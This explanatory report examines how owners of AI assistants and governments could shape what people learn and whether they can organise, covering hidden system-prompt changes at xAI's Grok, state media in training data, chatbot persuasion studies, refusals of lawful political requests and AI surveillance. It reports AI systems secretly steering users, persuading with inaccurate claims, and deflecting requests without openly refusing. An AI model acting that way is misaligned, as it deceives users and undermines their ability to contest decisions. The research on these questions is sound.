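A company or government that pays people and also runs the AI systems they use to get information can influence whether they find out about decisions they would object to. Experiments suggest that chatbots can quickly change people's political opinions when people discuss politics with them, but that secretly steering people during everyday use is much harder. Leaving out facts is probably a greater threat to people's ability to contest decisions, because a missing fact is hard to notice.

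### How many people get their news from AI

AI is a common way to look things up but still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in a large international survey used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called it their main source. Use was highest in the youngest age group, at 17%. Just under half of those who get news from chatbots said they often or always click through to the original source.

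In the United States, 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, according to a Pew Research Center survey that the newsletter Plainspoke (2026) summarised. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports from the same survey that many more adults, 77%, see such summaries at least sometimes.

People rarely ask chatbots for political advice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with its assistant Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 6% touched on politics, policy or social issues, and only one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. But a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, so whoever controls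 the chatbot may also influence which other sources people trust. That use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free.

A few companies provide most of these answers. By March 2026, Google had introduced its AI search summaries in every country in the Reuters Institute's survey except France, so one company could change what people read in dozens of countries at once. Counting the organisations that could change the answers most people in a country receive is more useful than counting providers. In China, 611 generative AI services had registered with the internet regulator by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the think tank CEIAS. But the same regulator sets political limits for all of them.

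### Where an owner can change an answer

Suppose the mother whose operation the health authority refused asks her assistant whether other patients have had the same refusal. The company that runs the assistant first trained its model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and then trained it further by rewarding the kinds of answers the company wanted. It also gives the model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of every conversation. Each of these steps could affect the reply, as could the company's decisions about sources, refusals and individual users.

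| What the owner controls | What could happen to the mother's question | How outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model has learned about the authority mainly from its press releases | Compare answers in several languages |
| Later training | The company has rewarded answers that defend public bodies | Compare different versions of the model |
| Hidden instructions | The model has orders to call refusals medically justified | Ask the same question before and after a change |
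| Choice of sources | The assistant's web search skips a patients' group | Compare its links with those from another search engine |
| Refusal | The assistant won't help her contact other patients | She would notice, unless it changes the subject |
| Personalisation | People who have complained before get vaguer answers | Ask from many different accounts |

Hidden instructions are the quickest to change, because changing them doesn't require retraining the model. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI said that someone changed the instructions without authorisation, and began publishing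 them. In July, Grok praised Hitler after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Users also noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions.

People caught these changes quickly, partly because the results were so strange. Nobody knows how many subtler changes companies have made. The mother probably wouldn't notice if her assistant described refusals a little more favourably than it had the month before.

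### State media in the training data

Governments can also influence AI systems they don't own by spreading their own text across the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. It found matching passages in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the copied text.

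To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, which anyone can download and modify. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other news from state-controlled papers had a weaker effect. The scripted news changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democracy.

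The researchers then looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, and about half the time for questions about other subjects. In a comparison of 37 countries, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to describe a government more favourably in the local language if the country's press was less free. Companies keep their training data secret, so these results don't prove that state media caused the difference. Waight and colleagues think the influence has been unintentional so far, but the possibility of such influence gives governments a reason to publish more text with AI models in mind.

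State media can make up a much larger share of the text in less common languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts its share of Uyghur web data at up to 17.8%. Developers can filter some of it out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers did this with Russian propaganda. But a company could use the same methods to remove writing by a government's critics.

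The same thing could happen on a smaller scale without censorship. State outlets usually publish their articles for free, while many newspapers charge readers or block AI companies from collecting their work. A health authority that publishes thousands of free pages about its decisions could therefore influence an assistant more than the few reporters who investigate it do.

### How well chatbots persuade people

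*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Chats with a model instructed to persuade moved people about 9 points further towards the model's side than chats with no persuasion did. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

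Facts worked better than storytelling or appeals to people's moral values. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, and each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Additional training also helped. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the replies of a small, freely available model. This made the small model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

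The most persuasive models were also less accurate. About 81% of all claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. In the most persuasive setups, which moved people by about 16 points, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An owner could therefore persuade people with mostly true statements. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

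Rand also worked on a 2025 *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues that tested chatbots during real election campaigns. In the American part, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia. The chatbot moved them towards its candidate by a couple of points. Rand told Scientific American that this was substantially more than one would expect from campaign adverts. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

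People who argue in writing without AI would be at a disadvantage against an institution that uses it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose and research the issues. AI systems still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed and gave the debaters extra coaching. AI seems to win by supplying more information faster than a person can, so access to AI may matter more than skill in arguing.

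#### Persuasion in everyday use

The people in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, but most everyday chatbot conversations are about something else. Velez and colleagues tested how well persuasion works in ordinary use by building an assistant for 3,160 registered voters in three US states. The voters were paid to use it regularly but chose what to talk about. For eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.

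The secret campaign shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation about basic income shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much, among voters whose assistant had no secret instructions. For a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points of support. Four in ten people in the secret campaign group never encountered an argument about basic income. The group also found the assistant slightly more biased than others did and was less willing to keep using it.

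This is good evidence that an owner can't easily change public opinion by slipping in a few remarks. It is less reassuring for people who live on AI rents. They would probably ask about their income far more often than these voters did, which would give the owner more chances to influence them. Annoyed users can leave only if there is another assistant to use. Velez and colleagues also kept the secret instructions restrained and didn't train the models to be more persuasive, so a determined company might change more minds.

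#### Opinions and actions

Changing people's survey answers is also different from changing what they do together. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. Talking to a persuasive chatbot made people 13 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 20 points more likely in another. But the models and tactics that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

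Signing an online petition is quick and safe, so we can't infer from these results whether a chatbot could bring people to a banned march or keep them away from one. But the results suggest that a chatbot's owner who wanted to prevent a protest wouldn't have to change anyone's mind. It might be enough for the chatbot to give no help or encouragement to people who already agreed with the protesters.

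### What an assistant leaves out

Before chatbots existed, China's censors already seemed more concerned with stopping people from gathering than with silencing criticism. In a study published in 2013, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of the government, which can help rulers see where things are going wrong, often stayed up. Crowds can threaten rulers, and the censors concentrated on posts about events where people had gathered or might gather, even if the posts supported the government. They removed many posts about a rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, though it had nothing to do with opposition to the state.

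Chinese AI models show a similar pattern. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities. They varied only the place names, whether the request involved organising other people, and whether it supported or opposed the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that four Chinese and four American models refused.

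| Request | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy, such as the United States | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Involves organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expresses an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models refused more than half of requests to organise people in support of the government and 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone, so they were less selective than the human censors seem to have been. The American models refused none of the requests set in a democracy. This is evidence that they do not yet obstruct political organising at home, though a later version or a hidden instruction could change that.

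Liu and colleagues can't show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models differ in many other ways. But providers in China are legally required to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. In an earlier study, *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 sensitive political questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of them, compared with 0% to 3% for Western models, according to CEIAS. The gap was smaller for less sensitive questions, according to the abstract, so general differences in technology probably don't explain all of it.

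Refusals are harder for outsiders to count than deleted posts, because only the person who asked sees them. Even that person may not recognise one. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers avoided the request without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. If the mother's assistant answered her question about other patients with a link to the authority's complaints form, she might think it had helped.

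An omission can also hide how many people share a grievance, which discourages each of them from protesting. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect secret persuasion because it has to appear in what a chatbot writes. An omission leaves no such text, so outsiders would need to know what the answer should have contained to detect it.

#### Why access may not be enough

Making the missing information available elsewhere may achieve little if people don't look for it. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

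Chen and Yang also gave some students temporary encouragement to read foreign news, including quizzes with small rewards. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped. They had mostly been unaware that the news was worth reading, rather than indifferent to it. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy, but they passed only a little of what they learned on to their roommates.

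A more honest assistant therefore has limited value to people who rely on another one if nothing leads them to try it. The mother has no reason to try another assistant unless she suspects that hers has left something out. A patients' group or a local reporter could lead her to suspect this, so such groups and reporters would matter even if good AI systems were free to everyone.

### Corrections, competition and open models

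AI systems can also help people see through false claims. In nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that this works even when people think they are talking to a human. An assistant could explain the health authority's rules to the mother, find a mistake in the refusal letter and draft an appeal, which might otherwise require a lawyer she can't afford. People with little money could challenge institutions more easily than they can today, if the assistant's owner lets it help them.

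Competition discourages companies from slanting their AI systems' answers, because a company that does so risks losing users. The slant may also stop working once people notice it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. Rivals also have an incentive to expose each other's failures.

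But competition works less well where the companies want the same thing. If one company's assistant hid complaints about that company, its rivals would gladly expose it. They would gain little, though, by pointing out that every assistant gave weak answers about raising taxes on AI companies. Whether to raise those taxes would be among the most important political questions in a country that used them to pay for everyone's income. Each company could decide on its own to weaken its assistant's answers, without conspiring with the others.

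Open models offer a different kind of protection. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can't change the copies people have already downloaded. If the company later altered its own assistant, people could compare it with their copy, keep using that copy, or retrain it. However, the downloaded copy includes any refusals or biases already in the weights. In tests by Liu and colleagues, two small open models, one American and one Chinese, refused 37% of requests set in China and 22% of those set elsewhere.

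A downloaded model also lacks information about events after its training. It could explain the law on medical appeals to the mother, but it would have to search the web to find out whether the authority had refused other patients last month. The search engine's operator could still leave those refusals out of the results, and the patients' stories might not be online at all. Open models therefore protect access to general knowledge better than access to news, which people need to discover new grievances.

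Someone checking a country could start with, say, fifty complaints against public bodies that court records or local newspapers have documented. They could ask each popular assistant about the complaints in ordinary words, from different accounts and in every main language, and then ask for help organising a lawful meeting about each one. If several assistants miss the same cases, the checker could then find out whether those assistants use the same model or search engine, and whether the companies behind them answer to the same regulator or have the same reason to withhold information.

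## Check whether people can still organise under surveillance

If the mother who was refused an operation finds other patients with the same complaint, they still have to act together, perhaps while the authorities read their messages and recognise their faces. Surveillance can prevent a protest by removing the few people who would start it and by frightening everyone else into hiding what they think. Evidence from China suggests digital surveillance prevents protests fairly well, and may also give officials less reason to spend money on the public. But closely watched populations have sometimes revolted.

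### Why removing a few people can stop a protest

Protest is a coordination problem, because whether it is worth going depends on how many others go. Marching alone is risky and achieves little. In a crowd of 100,000, each person is much less likely to be arrested, and the government is more likely to give way. A protest can therefore fail even if nearly everyone wants it to happen.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others they must see taking part before they join. In its example, 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins after seeing this, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, because everyone else would need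 to see at least two people rioting.

The first two rows below are Granovetter's, and the others apply the same rule to surveillance.

| Change to the crowd | Number who join |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The person with threshold 1 now needs to see 2 people | 1 |
| Police detain the person with threshold 50 beforehand | 50 |
| Police detain the person with threshold 0 beforehand | 0 |
| Fear raises everyone's threshold by 1 | 0 |

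If a share r of the crowd has joined, the next share is F(r), the proportion of people whose thresholds are r or lower. Participation stops growing when F(r) = r. This makes the outcome hard to predict from the average threshold. Suppose thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The riot stops at about four people if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone joins if it is 13.

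Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that when people behave slightly randomly, small changes in who is present affect the outcome less, presumably because somebody will occasionally join early and fill a gap. Police would then usually have to remove several likely organisers, but could still leave most of the public alone.

### Why revolts surprise people

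People who live under surveillance often can't tell how many others agree with them. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) attributed this to preference falsification, or hiding one's real political views because showing them is risky. Each person who hides their opposition makes the opposition look weaker, which gives others more reason to hide theirs. A government can therefore look secure when most people want it gone, then collapse after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly stronger.

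Kuran published this theory a few months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In a 1990 survey, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Researchers can partly measure hidden opinions with a list experiment. They ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, and give half the people a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If the average is 2.0 for the short list and 2.6 for the long one, about 60% of people agree with the extra statement. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in a 2024 study in China. More than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but the estimate from the list experiment was 50% to 70%. The results also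 suggested that fear of repression kept about 40% from joining protests against the regime.

### Informers in East Germany and Poland

In the 1980s, about one in a hundred East Germans secretly informed for the Stasi, the state security ministry. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studies whether the damage outlasted the state. The Stasi's district offices had different strategies, so otherwise similar counties on either side of a district border could have different numbers of informers. The paper uses these differences to estimate how the earlier surveillance affected people's lives after Germany reunified.

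Where the density of informers was one standard deviation higher (an increase of more than a third of the average), people's trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote, and they earned €84 a month less. IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, which summarises an earlier version of the research, estimates that turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying.

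These political effects are modest, but they persisted after the Stasi had gone. People who don't trust strangers are harder to organise, so surveillance could weaken protest movements even after it ends. Still, one of the densest networks of informers in history didn't save the East German government once the crowds were large enough.

Surveillance might even provoke resistance, though the best-known evidence for this is now weaker. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2024) corrected their earlier study of Upper Silesia, a region of communist Poland. That study compared the number of secret police officers in each municipality with the number of strikes linked to Solidarity, the independent trade union, and with sabotage, measured by how little people produced during supposedly voluntary Saturday work. Municipalities with more officers had more strikes but less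 sabotage.

To test whether the officers caused these differences, Hager and Krakowski used the fact that the secret police had pressured some Catholic priests into spying and recruiting informers. The Church decided where priests worked, so chance largely determined whether a municipality had a priest who would give in. In the original analysis, each extra officer increased strikes by 0.15 standard deviations. The correction reduced this estimate to 0.04, which was not statistically significant, while the effect on sabotage remained. The corrected test used only 216 municipalities, so it can't rule out a moderate increase in strikes or a small decrease.

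Testimonies from Polish dissidents suggest why using informers might backfire. Many people were angry about being watched, and some wanted to prove that they weren't informers. One dissident went on a public hunger strike to counter suspicions that he was a spy.

A camera or an AI system that scans messages gives people less reason to suspect their neighbours than a network of informants does. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises research by the political scientist Xu Xu, who used an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 explosion in Tianjin to study digital and in-person surveillance. Both discouraged political participation, but digital surveillance was less intrusive, which suggests that it could expand without much public resistance. It may therefore damage trust less than the Stasi's informants did and still be better at preventing protest.

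The fear may fade, however. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people more compliant in daily life, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. Fewer people would then stay at home out of fear, but the police could still find organisers.

### Databases and cameras in China

The Golden Shield Project, which China's police began planning in 1998, connects population databases to internet monitoring and to identity checks at stations, hotels and airports. If someone on a police blacklist books a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop them. In Granovetter's terms, the police stop a person with a low threshold before anyone else sees them act.

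Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared counties that had completed parts of this system with counties that hadn't, before and after completion. After the first phase, spending on local police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4% to 12% more in counties with the system. A later phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties. The number of political prisoners taken each year rose by about 0.1 per county, a large increase compared with the average of 0.13. The gap between pilot counties and others had closed by 2017, perhaps because police had already detained most of the dissidents they could find, or because people had learned to avoid the cameras.

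In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether officials buy facial recognition to control unrest and whether it works. They matched 9,267 protests, political demands and threats reported between 2014 and 2020 with local government contracts. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, the police there bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

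Police in China buy more facial recognition where they expect unrest, so comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which tends to make unrest more or less likely. Weather that normally increases unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This is fairly good evidence that the technology itself suppresses unrest, though the researchers don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

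Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. That leaves fewer officers who could refuse an order, so the public loses some of its remaining leverage. Police contracts also helped the facial recognition industry grow. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software, including software for commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so repression in one country may help pay for surveillance tools in others.

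### Whether cheap surveillance removes the reason to pay people

Xu starts from the problem that most autocrats don't know which citizens would organise a revolt, because people hide their views. They therefore provide public services and welfare to everyone, which keeps moderate people from joining the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, autocrats can arrest them more easily and have less reason to keep everyone else content.

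Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 would organise protests. Paying every adult $2,000 a year to keep the peace would cost $20 billion. Detaining the organisers at $100,000 each would cost $100 million, but the police have to know who they are. If their surveillance system finds all the organisers but also wrongly flags 1% of other adults, the police would detain about 101,000 people at a cost of roughly $10 billion, and would enrage many families. If it wrongly flags 0.01%, they would detain about 2,000 people for $200 million. More accurate surveillance therefore weakens the case for paying everyone.

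Spending in Chinese counties changed as the theory predicts. After the first phase of Golden Shield, welfare spending in the average county with the system was about 31 million yuan lower than it would otherwise have been, while security spending was about 29 million yuan higher. Agricultural spending was also lower. The total shortfall in welfare, agriculture and education, where the estimated shortfall was small and uncertain, was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so officials weren't simply moving money into security.

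Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea suggested that rulers buy off people they see as a threat. If surveillance reduces that threat, autocratic rulers have much less reason to keep paying people who live on AI rents, even though they can still afford to.

But welfare spending still grew in the counties with surveillance, only more slowly than elsewhere, so the evidence doesn't show that surveillance ends payments. The later street cameras had no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils, although there were about 2% fewer hospital beds than expected. The counties that finished Golden Shield first may also have differed from the others in ways that the comparison missed.

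Xu's theory also excludes rentier states, because it assumes that money is short. A government with large AI revenues could afford both surveillance and generous payments, and it might choose both because the payments could help it keep track of people, as China's minimum income scheme does. Most people in the Chinese counties had other income. Where people have no jobs, cutting their only income could turn moderates into radicals faster than the police could arrest them.

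The Chinese results apply much less directly to a democracy, where voters could remove a government that cut their income. Those results would matter more if surveillance first made it harder for an opposition to campaign.

### What AI adds

Reading everyone's messages with the Stasi's methods would be far too expensive, but AI has removed most of that cost. In a country with 10 million adults, matching the Stasi's coverage would take 100,000 informers. If each adult sends 50 messages a day, and each message is 20 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes), that makes 10 billion tokens a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, a price that some small models had reached by 2025, reading every message once would cost $1,000 a day.

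End-to-end encryption makes surveillance harder because it prevents the company that carries a message from reading it. But an AI assistant that drafts someone's messages or summarises their replies has to process the unencrypted text. People who organise through an assistant therefore depend on its owner to keep their plans private, even if the messaging app is secure.

Some officials already want to use language models in this way. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records, to warn the authorities about the movements of Uyghurs and others they considered high-risk. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone used its models to run such a system, so the report shows what officials were planning but doesn't tell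 us how well the system would work.

Democracies have also begun to use AI to look for political activity. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That September, a federal judge ruled that the government's wider campaign to arrest and deport noncitizen pro-Palestinian academics had unlawfully discouraged them from speaking. People whose right to stay can be revoked are in a similar position to people whose payments can be stopped.

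Large crowds can still defeat threats to identify and punish protesters, because punishing 100,000 people is politically difficult even when an AI system can easily recognise their faces. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban the Budapest Pride march and let the police use facial recognition to identify anyone who attended, with fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Organisers estimated that 100,000 to 200,000 people marched in June, far more than in earlier years, and the police later said they would not fine those who had attended. The marchers had advantages that many protesters lack, since Budapest's city government supported them and most of them risked only a fine.

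### When communication helps protesters

Technology that governments use to watch people can also help those people organise. In December 2011, Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) tested whether VK, the country's largest social network, had contributed to the protests. VK had spread first among people who studied with its founder, and then in their home cities. The study compared these cities with the home cities of students who had attended the same university a few years earlier or later. A 10% increase in the share of people using VK made a protest 4.6% more likely and increased turnout by 19%. Readers who need exact figures should check the paper's *Online Corrigendum*, published in 2023.

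Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that the social network VK made it easier for people who already wanted to protest to coordinate. It doesn't seem to have turned people against the government, since support for the government was higher in places where more people used VK. Cities where users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. Competition between AI assistants makes it harder for one owner to control what people learn, but it could also leave people without a common place to organise.

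An owner can also change a network after people come to rely on it. VK's founder left in 2014, saying he had refused to give the security services data about Ukrainian protest groups. Owners close to the Kremlin took full control that year, and Russian courts later convicted people for their posts on the site.

#### Whether people join because others do

University students in Hong Kong became less likely to join a protest when they learned that more of their fellow students planned to go than they had expected, and more likely to join when they learned that fewer did. Granovetter and Kuran both assume the opposite, that people become more willing to protest as more others take part. Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang ran the experiment around a pro-democracy march in July 2016. They first asked students to estimate how many of their fellow students would attend. The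 day before the march, they told a random group how many had said they planned to go.

One explanation is that people felt less needed when they knew others would turn up. The march was an annual, legal event with little risk of arrest, so students didn't need a crowd to protect them. That makes it a poor test of what people would do when joining is dangerous. In a later experiment in Germany, hearing that their own side would be larger made supporters of a left-leaning movement more willing to protest, but made supporters of a right-leaning movement less willing.

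Long-term participation seems to depend on friends. In another Hong Kong experiment, some of the same researchers paid students to attend a march in 2017. Those students were more likely to protest again the next year, but only if the researchers had also paid enough of the people they studied with. Surveillance that breaks up groups of friends or colleagues could therefore reduce long-term participation, even if most people are still free to attend.

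### Why mass campaigns fail more often

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns to remove a government or win independence had become less successful. From the 1960s to about 2010, their success rate was above 40%, and in the 1990s it was about 65%. After 2010, the rate fell below 34%, although people started more campaigns than in any earlier decade. About 8% of violent campaigns succeeded.

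Digital surveillance is one possible cause. It lets governments identify activists, and campaigns that organise online can gather crowds before they have built an organisation that can survive arrests. Chenoweth also points out that governments have learned from each other how to divide movements, more campaigns have had violent fringes, and campaigns have become smaller. At their peak, campaigns involved an average of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Trends across a few hundred very different campaigns can't show how much each cause contributed.

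Some campaigns still win quickly. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people who were already angry about corruption protested. Police killed at least 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

Chenoweth also argues that recent campaigns have relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation, which put more pressure on a government. People without jobs would have little choice but to rely on demonstrations, and would need larger crowds to have the same effect. The most useful evidence about a particular country would come from its recent lawful protests, including how many organisers the police contacted beforehand, whether anyone who attended later lost a payment or a permit, and whether people came back the next time.

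## Design an income that cannot be used as a threat

If people could lose their payment for going on a march, many would stay at home even when the march is legal. A payer can deter people in this way when the payment is revocable, meaning that the payer can cut it, delay it or attach conditions to it, lawfully or in practice. A government could stop one organiser's money, or warn that everyone will get less if the opposition wins. No design rules out both threats completely, but a good one makes it hard to single people out and slow to cut everyone's income.

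### Six ways to pay everyone

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control people would have over the capital that produces the income, such as data centres, robots and company shares. Philanthropy gives them none. With a universal basic income, they can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate the owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each citizen income-earning assets of their own. In the proposal that gives people the most control, citizens also hold devices that can shut down some of the machines.

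The ranking leaves out universal basic services, such as free housing, food and health care. They would rank near basic income, because the people who use them also own none of the capital. The times below are rough estimates for a country with working courts.

| Scheme | Who can stop it | How fast | What recipients can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donors | Before the next payment | Appeal to the donors' goodwill |
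| Universal basic income | The legislature, or whoever runs the payment system | A month for one person, one budget for everyone | Vote, or sue if the law gives them a right to the money |
| Universal basic services | The ministry, or the clinic or landlord that provides the service | A day for one person, years for a whole hospital system | Appeal, vote, or complain together with other users |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Whoever controls withdrawals | One budget | Vote for a government that will run the fund differently |
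| Universal basic capital | Directors who stop dividends, or a legislature that takes the shares | The next dividend, or one law | Vote as shareholders, sell, or sue |
| Capital with switches | The same people, if they can also disable the switches | Unknown | Shut down some of the capital |

More control over capital doesn't always make the income safer. A donor could put money into a trust and have no legal power to take it back, whereas a legislature could empty a sovereign wealth fund in one budget. Governments have taken privately owned assets too. Argentina nationalised more than $20 billion in private pension accounts in 2008. Two years later, Hungary told workers they would stop earning a state pension unless they moved their private pension savings to the state, and nearly all of them did.

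### What Musk, Altman and Amodei propose

In an April post, Elon Musk called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks*, 2026). Congress could change the amount of this large basic income in any budget. Musk expects AI and robots to produce so many goods that the cheques won't cause inflation. *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (Widerquist, 2026) calls this possible but naive. If Musk is wrong, a fixed cheque would lose value every year without any politician having to vote for a cut.

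Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, now favours giving people some control over capital. According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), he said in May that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. He preferred public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of AI computing power. Such a share would give people leverage only if they could withhold it. If it came as credits for OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could refuse to honour them.

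OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a national Public Wealth Fund in which every citizen would have a share. In July, the company proposed giving the government shares to hold in a public fund, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The stake would be worth about $125 per American, so if the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each person would get about $6 annually.

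Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the equity of the largest AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the fund at about $7 trillion and the first annual payment at $1,000 per person. That is far too little to live on. A seven-member commission would run the fund, and the government would get votes and board seats, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The companies or their shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer in court.

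A public stake also gives the government a reason to protect the companies. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Voters could come to favor protecting the companies too, since a rule that lowered AI profits would lower their own income.

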